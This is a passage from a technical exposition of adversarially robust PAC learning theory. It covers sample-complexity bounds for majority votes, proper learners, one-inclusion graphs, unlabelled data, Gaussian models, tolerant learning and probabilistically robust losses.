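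| Majority −1, f_2 dissents | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two classifiers give the same pair of outputs at both points, so the learner cannot use them to tell the points apart, even though the correct labels differ. Adding a third classifier, f_3, would solve this, because the majority of the three is right at both points. In general, 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers can be divided into two groups of 2^d − 1. If one group is wrong at the first point and the other is wrong at the second, the classifiers again give the same outputs at both points.

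Three further details complete the proof. First, so many classifiers fit the training sample that RERM is very unlikely to return the one with zero robust risk. Second, the input space contains many copies of the points, and in each copy a secret shuffle decides which point is which, so the copies in the learner's sample don't help it on a new copy. Third, with high probability, the region of a test example contains the first point if its label is +1 and the second if its label is −1.

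A new copy has four nearly equally likely cases, depending on the test label and on which of the two points is which. Whatever labels the learner's classifier gives the two points, it errs in two of the four cases. Its average robust risk is therefore above 0.49, and since the risk is never more than 1, the risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This argument applies to every way of combining the classifiers that RERM returned, not only majority votes.

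The lower bound applies to learners that can use H only through RERM. A learner with a full description of H could search it directly without calling RERM. For half-spaces, d\* is at most d, so the number of calls is modest, although a single call can be very hard to compute.

### A proper learner from the same vote

A vote is awkward if the application requires a single member of H. If the projection number K of H is finite, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/K of the voters dissent, so a learner can find a member that approximates the vote well enough.

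Hanneke and Shaeiri apply this property to the minimisers from all subsets of the sample and return the resulting member of H. If this classifier errs on a left-out example, at least 1/K of the minimisers trained without that example must err at the same witness. The two counting steps still work with 1/K in place of one half, and they give

2^(q/(4K)) ≤ 4K·(eq/d)^d.

The number q of leave-one-out mistakes is therefore at most of order K·d·log K.

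A majority vote of the classifiers for different t might again fall outside H, so the learner needs another way to reach high probability. It picks on the order of log(1/δ) of the classifiers at random and keeps the one with the lowest empirical robust risk on a separate part of the sample. At least half of the classifiers have a robust risk of at most twice the average, so the selection very probably includes one of these. This gives the realizable sample complexity already quoted for proper learners, (K·d·log K + log(1/δ))/ε.

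The best earlier bound, which Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2020 for the ordinary loss, multiplied both d·log K and log(1/δ) by K².

Restricting the learner to H can still greatly increase the number of examples required. When arbitrary regions are allowed, the proper learner's guarantee requires K·log K times as many examples as the vote's, apart from constants. For half-spaces on 784-pixel pictures, K is at most 786, so this factor can be as large as about 5,200. With balls of a fixed radius, half-spaces need neither method, because a single run of RERM already succeeds.

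## How the number of examples depends on the regions and the data

The vote's rates, of order d/ε and d/ε², hold for every perturbation map and every distribution, and no smaller rates hold in all these cases. A learner may need far fewer examples for a particular map or distribution.

### Learning with infinite VC dimension

When every region is the whole input space, the learner only has to choose between the two constant classifiers, as in the earlier example. This is true even if the input space is infinite and H contains every possible classifier, so that d is infinite and no learner succeeds for the ordinary loss. In the realizable setting all examples have the same label, so one example is enough to make the choice. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) use this example in *Adversarially Robust Learning* to point out that a finite d is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary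 once U is fixed.

They also give a less extreme case, in which inputs have infinitely many features, H contains all half-spaces through the origin, and the adversary may set every feature except the first k to any value. As with the unlimited feature in the theorem of Cullina and colleagues, the learner can drop the corruptible features. It then learns a half-space in k dimensions, which takes on the order of k examples for fixed ε and δ.

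### Knowing the regions of unseen inputs

When d is infinite, the learner may need to know U at points outside its training sample. One example uses infinitely many triples of points a_i, b_i and z_i. Every classifier in H labels each a_i +1 and each b_i −1, and H contains every labelling of the points z_i. Only the a_i and b_i occur as original inputs. Each input belongs to its own region, and each z_i belongs to the region of either a_i or b_i, but not both.

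A learner given U can achieve a robust risk of 0 without data by labeling z_i +1 if z_i lies in the region of a_i and −1 otherwise. Montasser and colleagues compare it with what they call a local learner, which is given H but only the regions of its training inputs. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides which region contains each z_i, and let D be uniform on the 6m examples from 3m triples. A sample of m examples leaves at least two thirds of the triples unseen. In an unseen triple, the local learner labels z_i wrongly with probability 1/2, which causes a robust loss on one of the triple's two examples. Its average robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

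Adversarial training and the voting methods of 2019 and 2026 are local, because RERM uses only the regions of the training examples. Their guarantees still hold because they assume a finite d, whereas here H shatters all the z_i. A learner that is near-optimal for every class and every map U must also use the regions of points outside the training set.

### The global one-inclusion graph

The near-optimal learner of 2022 generalises a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 for the ordinary loss. Given n inputs, they draw a graph with one vertex for each labelling that H can produce, and join two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. If H is the class of thresholds and the n inputs are distinct, the n + 1 labellings form a path.

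Suppose the learner knows all the labels but one. If both values are still possible, the two candidate labellings share an edge. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the missing label from the labelling the edge points to. The number of edges leaving a labelling, its out-degree, is the number of leave-one-out mistakes the learner makes if that labelling is true. Some choice of directions keeps every out-degree at or below d, so the average risk after n − 1 examples is at most d/n. On the path for thresholds, pointing all edges the same way gives out-degrees of at most 1.

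This argument breaks down for the robust loss, because the learner receives z instead of x. Two points of the same region may lead to different graphs with different directions, and hence to different predictions. Montasser and colleagues therefore build a single graph that covers all datasets of size n:

- Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples, possibly with repeats, on which some classifier in H has no robust loss.
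- An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if the two remaining examples have opposite labels and some point z lies in both of their regions. Each such z gives a separate edge.

An edge means that if a learner has seen the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z, it cannot tell which of the two remaining examples produced z.

For a small case, take thresholds with r = 0.5 and n = 2, and let 1, 2 and 3 be the only possible inputs. Write 1− for the example (1, −1), and so on. A threshold t has no robust loss on (x, −1) if t > x + 0.5, and none on (x, +1) if t ≤ x − 0.5. The only dataset with both labels that a threshold can handle is {1−, 3+}, for t between 1.5 and 2.5. Six datasets have only negative labels and six have only positive ones, so the graph has 13 vertices. All its edges meet at {1−, 3+}:

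| Neighbour of {1−, 3+} | Shared example | Points z in both regions |
|---|---|---|
| {1−, 2−} | 1− | 2.5 |
| {1−, 3−} | 1− | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| {2+, 3+} | 3+ | 1.5 |
| {1+, 3+} | 3+ | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The other eight datasets have no edges. For instance, the training example 2− means that t must exceed 2.5, so no possible input can be robustly positive and there is nothing left to learn.

The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. It counts examples instead of edges because one mislabelled point in a region makes the robust loss 1. If all edges point towards the dataset {1−, 3+}, its adversarial out-degree is 0 and each of its four neighbours has adversarial out-degree 1. If they all point away from {1−, 3+}, its adversarial out-degree is 2.

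To classify z, the learner lists every example whose region contains z and that forms a vertex when added to the training sample. If all of these examples have the same label, it outputs that label. If both labels occur, it looks for a completed dataset whose edges to the datasets with the other label all point toward it, and outputs the label of the example added to that dataset. At most one label can have such a dataset, and if neither does, the learner outputs +1.

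In the small case, let all edges point towards {1−, 3+} and let the training example be 1−. At z = 1.5, the possible completions are 1− and 2−, so the learner outputs −1. At z = 2.5, the completions are 2−, 3− and 3+, and the edges point to 3+, so it outputs +1. If the fresh example is (2, −1), the output at z = 2.5 is a robust mistake, which corresponds to the outgoing edge of {1−, 2−}.

In general, if all the edges at a left-out example point into its dataset, the learner labels that example's whole region correctly. The average robust risk after n − 1 examples is therefore at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n.

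### Why the best orientation gives a near-optimal learner

The learner of Montasser and colleagues chooses edge directions that minimize the largest adversarial out-degree. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case average robust risk is at most four times that of any learner with n examples. This bound holds in the realizable setting for every H and every U.

The proof uses any competing learner A to direct the edges. Given a dataset of 2n examples, it trains A on n random draws from the dataset. If A errs somewhere in an example's region less than half the time when the draws miss that example, the proof points the example's edges into the dataset. This rule never points an edge both ways. Draws that miss the differing example come from the examples the two datasets share, and each time A gives z only one label, which is wrong for one of the two datasets.

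An example can then have an outgoing edge only if A errs on it at least half the time when it is missing from the draws. It is missing with probability at least 1/2, so each example with an outgoing edge adds at least 1/4 to A's expected number of robust errors on the dataset. If A's average robust risk is ρ, that expected number is at most 2nρ, so at most 8nρ of the 2n examples have outgoing edges. This is a fraction of at most 4ρ, and the best choice of edge directions gives a fraction no larger than that.

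### A dimension for each class and map

The same graph yields a dimension, written g here. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph on datasets of size n has, however we direct its edges, a dataset with adversarial out-degree at least n/3. **H is robustly PAC learnable with respect to U exactly when g is finite.** In the realizable setting, the sample complexity is at least of order g/ε and at most of order

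(g·log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

When every region is the whole space, the graph has no edges for n > 1, so g = 1 even if d is infinite. In the small threshold case, g = 3. For n ≥ 3, no dataset has edges at more than one of its examples, so adversarial out-degrees are at most 1, which is less than n/3 for n ≥ 4.

The dimension determines learnability in principle, but it is hard to compute. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that the graph may have infinitely many vertices and edges, and that researchers still lack a simpler characterisation.

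In 2022, the general upper bound on g in terms of the hypothesis class was of order d·d\*, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that g is at most of order d, and Montasser proved this in 2026. The bound of 60d leave-one-out mistakes for the binomial vote also gives a short proof. For each edge, we train the vote on the n − 1 examples that the edge's two datasets share, and point the edge to the dataset whose remaining example has the label the vote gives z. Every example with an outgoing edge is then a leave-one-out mistake, so no adversarial out-degree exceeds 60d, and g is at most 180d.

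There is still no exact formula for the sample complexity of each class H and map U. The 2022 paper proposes the full-degree dimension, which is defined without edge directions. It is the largest n for which there is a finite collection of datasets of size n where every example of every dataset has an edge to another dataset in the collection. With U(x) = {x}, it equals d. In the small threshold case it is 1, because {1−, 3+} is the only dataset of size 2 with edges at both examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* lists as an open problem the conjecture that this dimension determines the sample complexity for every H and U, up to factors that depend only on ε and δ.

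### What unlabelled data buys

Suppose we change the triples so that z_i belongs to the regions of both a_i and b_i. In the realizable setting, at most one of a_i and b_i can then occur. The learner already knows their labels, because every classifier in H labels a_i as +1 and b_i as −1. To label z_i, the learner has to find out which of the two occurs, and an unlabelled input reveals this as well as a labelled one.

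Unlabelled inputs are usually much cheaper than labelled ones. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, measure their value with two dimensions:

- VC_U is the largest number of inputs for which, whatever labels we assign to them, some classifier in H gives every point of each region the label assigned to its input.
- RS_U, the robust shattering dimension, is the largest number of points z_i that have inputs a_i and b_i, with z_i in both regions, such that for every choice of one input from each pair, some classifier in H labels the whole region of each chosen a_i +1 and of each chosen b_i −1.

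VC_U is at most RS_U, which is at most d. In the realizable setting, a learner without unlabelled data needs at least order RS_U/ε labelled examples. With enough unlabelled data, order VC_U/ε labelled examples suffice, apart from logarithms and a term for δ. For N of the modified triples, VC_U is 0 and RS_U is N, so with enough unlabelled data the number of labels needed no longer grows with N, although the learner still has to see about as many inputs in total. Attias and colleagues note that the ordinary loss has no comparable gap.

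Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each classifier in H with its corrupted version, which outputs ⊥ wherever the classifier is not constant on the region. The corrupted versions can produce every pattern of −1 and +1 on at most VC_U inputs.
2. Use the labelled examples and the ordinary loss to learn a classifier h_1 with risk at most ε/3. It need not be robust.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with h_1.
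4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the result.

At most a fraction ε/3 of the new labels are wrong, so the best classifier in H has a robust risk of at most ε/3 under them. The robust learner comes within another ε/3 of this risk, and switching back to the true labels adds at most ε/3 more. In 2022, the robust learner required order d·d\*/ε unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithms. The 2026 agnostic guarantee lowers this to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because its error term shrinks when the best risk is small.

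Even with unlabelled samples, proper learners still fail on some distribution at every sample size. In the realizable setting, a proper learner can succeed if it knows exactly which inputs can occur. It can discard every classifier that is not constant on each of those inputs' perturbation regions, then run ERM on the rest. In the hidden-point class, only the correct classifier remains.

The savings are smaller in the agnostic setting. If the best robust risk in H is η, the four steps guarantee a robust risk of about 3η with order VC_U/ε² labels, up to logarithms. h_1 can now mislabel up to a fraction η of the inputs, and these errors count both in the best classifier's risk and in the return to the true labels. To guarantee η + ε, a learner needs order RS_U/ε² labels, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. With only order VC_U labels, some problems force a risk of nearly 1.5η.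 For η = 0.04, the method guarantees about 0.12 and the lower bound is about 0.06. Attias and colleagues leave the best possible factor open.

### Two Gaussian classes

Even with balls of a fixed radius, the number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the distribution. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two equally likely classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres, θ for the label +1 and −θ for −1, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. θ has Euclidean norm √p, and σ is at most a small multiple of p^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate by up to r.

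A learner can do well on the ordinary loss with one example by using w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose p = 10,000, σ = 5, and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. On a fresh example, the score multiplied by the label averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The risk is therefore well under 0.1 per cent.

The same weights do badly on the robust loss. By the margin formula, the adversary can lower the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is 1 or −1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, so its absolute value averages about 4.1. At r = 0.25, the adversary can lower the score by about 10,200, which is more than the average score, so the robust risk is about 1/2. The noise in different coordinates largely cancels in the ordinary score, but the adversary can exploit every coordinate at once.

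Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise. With four examples, the adversary can lower the score by only about 5,400, and the robust risk falls below 0.1 per cent. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging on the order of r²√p examples is enough for any r up to 1/4, and that one example is enough when r is at most p^(−1/4)/4.

**For a fixed radius, every learner needs at least order √p/log p examples.** In the proof, the coordinates of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector m whose coordinates have variance n/(n + σ²), and the largest coordinate is about √(2·ln p·n/(n + σ²)). If the largest coordinate is at most r, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one, without knowing the classifier. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier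 can have an average error below 1/2.

The attack works when n is below about r²σ²/(2·ln p), which is of order √p/log p because σ² is of order √p. The bound shows that the required number of examples grows with p, but it is weak at ordinary image sizes. For σ² = √p/4 and r = 0.25, it implies only that about four examples are too few at p = 10^8, and about 280 at p = 10^12.

### Why this does not contradict the worst-case rates

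Half-spaces have d = p + 1, so their worst-case sample complexity in the realizable setting is of order p/ε for both losses. For p = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a million examples, ignoring constants. The Gaussian problem with the same p is much easier than the worst case for both losses, especially the ordinary one. One example is enough for the ordinary loss and four for the robust loss.

The 2026 result compares the two losses on their hardest distributions, so it does not imply that they need the same number of examples on every distribution. Montasser and colleagues made the same distinction in 2019. They added that learning under a specific distribution is harder to characterise, because ERM is not always optimal there even for the ordinary loss.

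Unlabelled inputs help here too. With p = 10,000 and σ = 5, the classifier trained on one labelled example labels other inputs almost perfectly. The learner can therefore average those inputs with their new labels and get a robust classifier without more labelled examples.

A small change in the distribution can also remove the gap. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a suitable multiple of p^(−1/4), one example again suffices for the ordinary loss. No linear classifier has a low robust risk once r exceeds 3τ, and at smaller radii linear classifiers need order r²p/log p examples. But if r is below 1, the adversary cannot change the sign of a coordinate, so a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes every perturbation and needs only one example for the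 robust loss too.

MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, so they resemble data from this second model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer training pictures to reach a given accuracy under attack. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are not close to binary.

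## Weaker requirements than the worst case

Tolerance and probabilistic robustness are both weaker requirements than learning under the robust 0/1 loss. Tolerance compares the learner with the best classifier in H, but measures that classifier on slightly larger regions. Probabilistic robustness changes the loss itself to ignore mistakes on a small fraction of the region. Under either requirement, simple learners can succeed where RERM may fail, though not for every class.

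### Comparing with the best classifier on larger balls

Let U(x) be the ball of radius r around x and V(x) the ball of radius (1+γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. A γ-tolerant learner must return a classifier ĥ that satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

R_U(ĥ) ≤ (lowest R_V(h) among the classifiers h in H) + ε.

When the tolerance γ is 0, this is ordinary robust learning. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) introduced the idea. The radius is usually somewhat arbitrary, and few people would have a reason to prefer 0.031, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, to 0.034, the radius with a tolerance of 0.1.

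A small tolerance can still weaken the guarantee a great deal. In the earlier problem, the input 0 has label −1 and probability 0.6, and the input 0.8 has label +1 and probability 0.4. At r = 0.38 the two regions are disjoint, and some threshold has a robust risk of 0. With γ = 0.1 the radius grows to 0.418, the regions overlap, and the lowest robust risk is 0.4, so a classifier that always answers −1 satisfies the tolerant guarantee.

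The first tolerant learner of Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner uses a technique called perturb-and-smooth, which resembles methods that are popular in practice:

1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1+γ)r around it, and keep the label.
2. Run an ordinary learner, such as ERM, on these points to get a classifier h.
3. To classify a point z, take the majority label that h gives to the ball of radius γr around z.

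In the realizable setting, where some classifier in H has no loss on the larger balls, comparing volumes shows why this works. Suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels some z within r of x. Then h mislabels at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the large ball around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1+γ))^p of its volume. So h errs on a random point of the large ball with probability at least half that fraction. The robust risk of the smoothed classifier is therefore at most 2(1+1/γ)^p times the ordinary risk of h on the perturbed data.

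To reduce the robust risk to ε, the learner must make the ordinary risk of h smaller than ε by that factor. For p = 10 and γ = 0.1, the factor is about 50 billion. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore give a sample complexity of order d·(1+1/γ)^O(p)/ε, and they show that perturb-and-smooth can fail altogether without tolerance. Their second learner uses sample compression and needs order p·d·log(1+1/γ)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even in the agnostic setting.

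### RERM with a random enlargement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted a tolerant learner that simply minimises an empirical risk and returns a member of H. They allow arbitrary regions and measure tolerance as a distance, written s here. The enlarged region contains every point within s of U(x). For balls, s equals γr.

Their method requires the hypothesis class to be regular. A class is α-regular if, for every classifier h in it, every point z lies in some closed ball of radius α that h gives a single label. The point z need not be the centre of the ball, so it can lie very close to the decision boundary. Half-spaces are regular for every α, because a ball of any size fits on either side of a flat boundary. A classifier that labels only a square +1 is not regular, because no ball inside the square contains its corner. The hidden-point classifiers of Montasser and colleagues also fail the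 condition, because each hidden point has a different label from all the points near it.

Smooth boundaries satisfy the condition if they don't bend too sharply or come too close to themselves. The reach of a boundary is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the boundary has a unique nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a classifier whose boundary is a closed smooth surface of reach α is α/2-regular.

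The algorithm, TolRERM, draws a random distance e between a = εδs/7 and s, enlarges every training region by e, and runs RERM on the enlarged regions.

The proof replaces each region enlarged by e with a finite list of test points. It covers the region with balls of radius a/2 and keeps the centres that lie in the region. Suppose h mislabels a point z of the region enlarged by only e − a. By regularity, z lies in a ball B of radius a/2 that h mislabels throughout. Every point of B is within a of z, so B lies inside the region enlarged by e. Some centre in the cover is within a/2 of the centre of B, so it is a test point inside B, and h mislabels it. The loss on the test points is therefore at least the loss on the region enlarged by e − a. It is at most the loss on the region enlarged by e, because every test point lies in that region.

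A region of diameter D needs on the order of (D/a)^p test points. This number is very large in high dimensions, but the earlier bound on the VC dimension of the loss class for finite regions depends on it only logarithmically. Uniform convergence therefore holds for the loss on the test points, which the learner never has to construct.

The distance is chosen at random because the lowest empirical robust risk can jump as the regions grow. In the earlier sample of four threshold examples, this risk rises from 0 to 1/4 when the radius reaches 0.3. A learner that enlarged its regions to just past such a jump could not compare its result with the risk just before the jump. But this risk never falls as the regions grow, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it can have few large jumps. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, it rises by at most ε/3 between e − a and e.

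Apart from smaller logarithmic terms, the number of examples that suffices is of order

d·p·log(D/(sεδ))/ε².

For linear classifiers whose boundaries lie within a fixed distance W of the origin, this is roughly p²/ε² for every perturbation map. Without tolerance, every proper learner fails on this class for some map, as the sphere construction showed.

That construction fails under tolerance because the comparison becomes much less demanding. In the version in the plane with W = 1 and m = 10, about 30 million arcs each correspond to a different set of 10 of the 30 examples. Suppose the arcs are equally long and s = 0.01. Every classifier labels some point of the circle +1, and more than 95,000 arcs come within 0.01 of that point. Since 19 examples have only 92,378 subsets of size 10, these arcs involve at least 20 of the 30 examples. Every classifier therefore has a loss on at least 20 of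 the enlarged regions. At least 10 of those belong to the 20 examples that can occur, so the lowest risk on the enlarged regions is at least 1/2, although it was 0 on the original ones.

For classes that are not regular, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a similar guarantee in which the VC dimension of the robust loss class for balls replaces d. They also show that if the regions are arbitrary, the learner needs more than random samples from each region, because some problems require on the order of (D/s)^p such samples. Their algorithm therefore calls RERM directly.

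### Almost proper learners

The regularity condition is unnecessary if the learner may smooth its output. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) again use balls as the perturbation regions and propose RERM-and-Smooth, which runs RERM once on the larger balls, then classifies each point z by the majority label in the ball of radius γr around it. They call the method "almost proper" because its output is a slightly smoothed version of a classifier in H.

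Smoothing solves this problem for the hidden-point class. RERM may return a classifier whose hidden points lie in the perturbation regions of the wrong examples, but those points have no volume, so they never affect a majority. The smoothed classifier therefore always predicts +1 on the relevant regions and has zero robust risk.

The general proof also uses a finite list of test points in each large ball V(x). Ordinary VC theory gives a list of order d/η points that contains a mistake of h whenever h mislabels at least a fraction η of V(x). If the smoothed classifier errs anywhere in U(x), h mislabels at least half of some small ball, and η can be a third of the fraction that the small ball fills. The list then contains a mistake. The logarithm of its length is of order log d + p·log(1+1/γ), so in the realizable setting the sample complexity is, up to further logarithmic factors, of order

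(d·(log d + p·log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Perturb-and-smooth needs a number of examples exponential in p because its ordinary learner may make its few mistakes anywhere. RERM checks for mistakes throughout the large ball, which reduces the exponential factor to its logarithm.

A second method, RERM-and-Discretize, also covers the agnostic setting. It lays a grid over the input space so that every point is within γr of a grid point, runs RERM on the grid points in each large ball, and gives each z the label of its nearest grid point. If z is within r of x, its nearest grid point is within (1+γ)r of x, so RERM has already counted any mistake at z. This removes the log d but adds a log p beside log(1+1/γ), and the agnostic bound has ε² in place of ε.

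Ashtiani and colleagues also apply the idea to unlabelled data. In the realizable setting, their learner runs RERM on every labelling of the unlabelled inputs, keeps the classifiers that have no robust loss, and uses the labelled examples to choose among them. The number of labels needed depends on VC_V (the version of VC_U for the larger balls) and only logarithmically on the number of unlabelled inputs. However, with N unlabelled inputs, the learner has to call RERM 2^N times.

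The final smoothing step cannot always be left out. For every radius r, every input dimension and every limit on γ, the 2025 paper constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can tolerantly learn, even in the realizable setting. It modifies the hidden-point class by giving each classifier its own prime number q. Where the classifier is supposed to have a robust loss on the input x_i, it mislabels the points

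x_i + r/q, x_i + r/q², x_i + r/q³, …

These points come arbitrarily close to x_i, so the classifier has a robust loss at every positive radius. Different primes never produce the same point, so the VC dimension is still 1. The larger balls are disjoint, and each classifier has the same losses on them as on the smaller ones. A proper learner therefore has to guess which examples to accept a loss on, as it does without tolerance.

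### What tolerance still buys

In 2022, tolerance reduced the best known sample complexity from exponential to linear in d. The 2026 votes of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri removed that advantage, since they need only order d/ε examples in the realizable setting without any tolerance. Leaving out the terms for δ and some logarithms, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Learner | Output | Where it measures the best classifier | Order of the number of examples |
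|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | smoothed classifier | larger balls | d·(1+1/γ)^O(p)/ε |
| TolRERM, for regular classes | member of H | enlarged regions | d·p·log(D/(sεδ))/ε² |
| RERM-and-Smooth | smoothed member of H | larger balls | d·(log d + p·log(1+1/γ))/ε |
| Vote of 2026 | majority vote | original regions | d/ε |

For images of 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, the factor p·log(1+1/γ) is about 1,880, so the tolerant guarantee requires far more data than the stricter one. The TolRERM bound also has ε² because its theorem covers the agnostic setting, where the vote needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

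Tolerance still allows simpler learners. TolRERM and RERM-and-Smooth call RERM once, whereas a zero-tolerance learner that can use H only through RERM sometimes needs at least d\* calls. TolRERM also returns a single member of H, which is easier to store and inspect than a vote among several classifiers.

Ashtiani and colleagues ask whether their methods can avoid the dependence on p when γ = 1. When the learner need not be almost proper, the vote already avoids it, because any zero-tolerance guarantee implies a tolerant one. The vote does not answer the question for almost proper learners, since a vote need not resemble any one classifier in H.

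### Ignoring a small fraction of the region

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, keep the regions and relax the loss. They choose a probability distribution on each region, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and a level ρ from 0 up to but not including 1. Let q be the probability that h mislabels a random point of U(x). The probabilistically robust loss is

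ℓ_ρ(h; x, y) = 1 if q > ρ, and 0 otherwise.

For example, let U(0) be the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 with the uniform distribution, and let the label of 0 be +1. The threshold classifier with t = −0.49 mislabels the points below −0.49, which make up 1 per cent of the region. Its loss is 1 when ρ = 0, because 0.01 is greater than ρ, and drops to 0 when ρ = 0.05.

| Part of the region that h mislabels | Robust 0/1 loss | Loss with ρ = 0 | Loss with ρ = 0.05 |
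|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a single point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even ρ = 0 does not quite give the robust 0/1 loss, because a single point has probability 0 under the uniform distribution.

In one dimension, setting ρ = 0.05 weakens the requirement only slightly, since the threshold has to stay 0.45 away from the input instead of 0.5. It weakens the requirement much more in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre. For a half-space and a Euclidean ball in 784 dimensions, a boundary only 0.06r from x leaves 95 per cent of the ball correctly labelled. The loss is then 0, even though an attacker who may move the input by r needs only about 6 per cent of that distance to cause a mistake.

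Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe the corresponding opponent as lazy because it draws perturbations at random instead of searching for the worst one. The loss suits accidental noise better than a deliberate attack.

Learning under the weaker requirement can take far fewer examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, states that the sample complexity of worst-case robust learning can be arbitrarily high on problems where the probabilistic version needs no more examples than ordinary ERM. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, describe the reduction as exponential for certain classes.

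The hidden-point class shows such a gap. On a block of 3m examples, a proper learner needs more than m examples to achieve low robust risk. When perturbations are drawn uniformly from balls, hidden points have probability 0, so every classifier built on that block has zero probabilistic loss on all 3m examples. The learner can therefore return any of these classifiers without seeing data.

### When a relaxed loss allows proper learning

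This saving depends on the class. Raman and colleagues (2023) prove that, for balls with the uniform distribution and for every ρ, some class of VC dimension at most 1 is not properly learnable under the probabilistic loss. Their lower bound has the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7, as the one for the robust loss.

Isolated hidden points are no longer enough for such a proof, since a classifier must now mislabel more than a fraction ρ of a region to incur a loss there. Giving each classifier its own large patch would not work either, because the construction needs arbitrarily many disjoint patches. With ρ = 0.05, fewer than 20 of the required size fit into one region.

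However, the classifiers can share most of their mistakes. Suppose they all mislabel the same 5 per cent of each region, away from the input itself. Wherever a classifier should have a loss of 1, it also mislabels a tiny patch that no other classifier mislabels. This takes it just above 5 per cent and raises its loss from 0 to 1. The shared mistakes do not increase the VC dimension, because all classifiers give those points the same label, and only one classifier mislabels each of the extra patches. All patterns of losses can therefore occur while the VC dimension stays at 1.

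The difficulty comes from the jump at ρ, and a loss that rises gradually avoids it. Raman and colleagues show that ERM properly learns every class of finite VC dimension, for every choice of perturbations, if the loss is a Lipschitz function of q. This means that its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. One such loss is

min(q/ρ, 1).

At q = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05 it is 0.2, and a tiny extra patch changes it only slightly. The sample complexity is of order

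(d·log(1/(ρε))/ρ² + log(1/δ))/ε².

The factor 1/ρ² is 400 at ρ = 0.05, and halving ρ roughly quadruples the number of examples in the bound. As ρ shrinks to 0, the loss approaches the worst case and the guarantee disappears.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity and applies one random perturbation, such as a shift, to every training input. The perturbed inputs form an ordinary sample, on which a class of finite VC dimension cannot fit random signs well. Averaging the classifiers' outputs over many perturbations cannot improve the fit, and the loss multiplies the fit by at most the loss's largest slope. A finite VC dimension is sufficient here but not always necessary. Raman and colleagues find perturbations that blur the sine-wave classifiers, whose VC dimension is infinite, enough for a proper learner to learn them.

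The gradual loss is never below the probabilistic loss at level ρ and never above the robust 0/1 loss, so it also gives a guarantee for RERM. Running RERM on the full regions achieves a probabilistic risk within ε of the lowest robust risk in H, with a number of examples of the same order. This holds for any fixed distribution on the perturbations, and RERM does not need to know the distribution. So if some classifier in H has a low robust risk, RERM finds a classifier that rarely errs on more than a fraction ρ of a region, even where it fails to find a robust one.

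The learner can also minimise the probabilistic loss at a stricter level ρ\* < ρ. Its risk at level ρ is then within ε of the lowest risk at level ρ\*, and the bound contains 1/(ρ−ρ\*)² instead of 1/ρ². Raman and colleagues treat tolerance as another case of the same argument, which uses a loss with uniform convergence that lies between the loss used to judge the learner and the stricter loss used for comparison. In TolRERM, this intermediate loss is the loss on the test points.

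### Charging for mistakes at x

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, object that the probabilistic loss can be 0 when the classifier is wrong at x itself. In the interval example, suppose a classifier labels the points from −0.01 to 0.01 as −1 and all others as +1. It mislabels the input 0 but only 2 per cent of the region, so its probabilistic loss at ρ = 0.05 is 0. If the only other input is 10, whose true label is also +1, and the classifier also assigns −1 to the points within 0.01 of it, the ordinary risk is 1 but the probabilistic risk is still 0. Minimising the probabilistic loss therefore does not favour a classifier that labels both inputs correctly over this one.

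When x belongs to U(x), the robust 0/1 loss counts any error at x itself. Averaging over the region removes this guarantee, so the probabilistic risk does not always lie between the ordinary risk and the robust risk, although its designers intended it to.

Bungert and colleagues correct the loss by setting it to 1 if h mislabels x or if q > ρ. The corrected risk is

R(h) + P[h(x) = y, but h mislabels more than a fraction ρ of U(x)].

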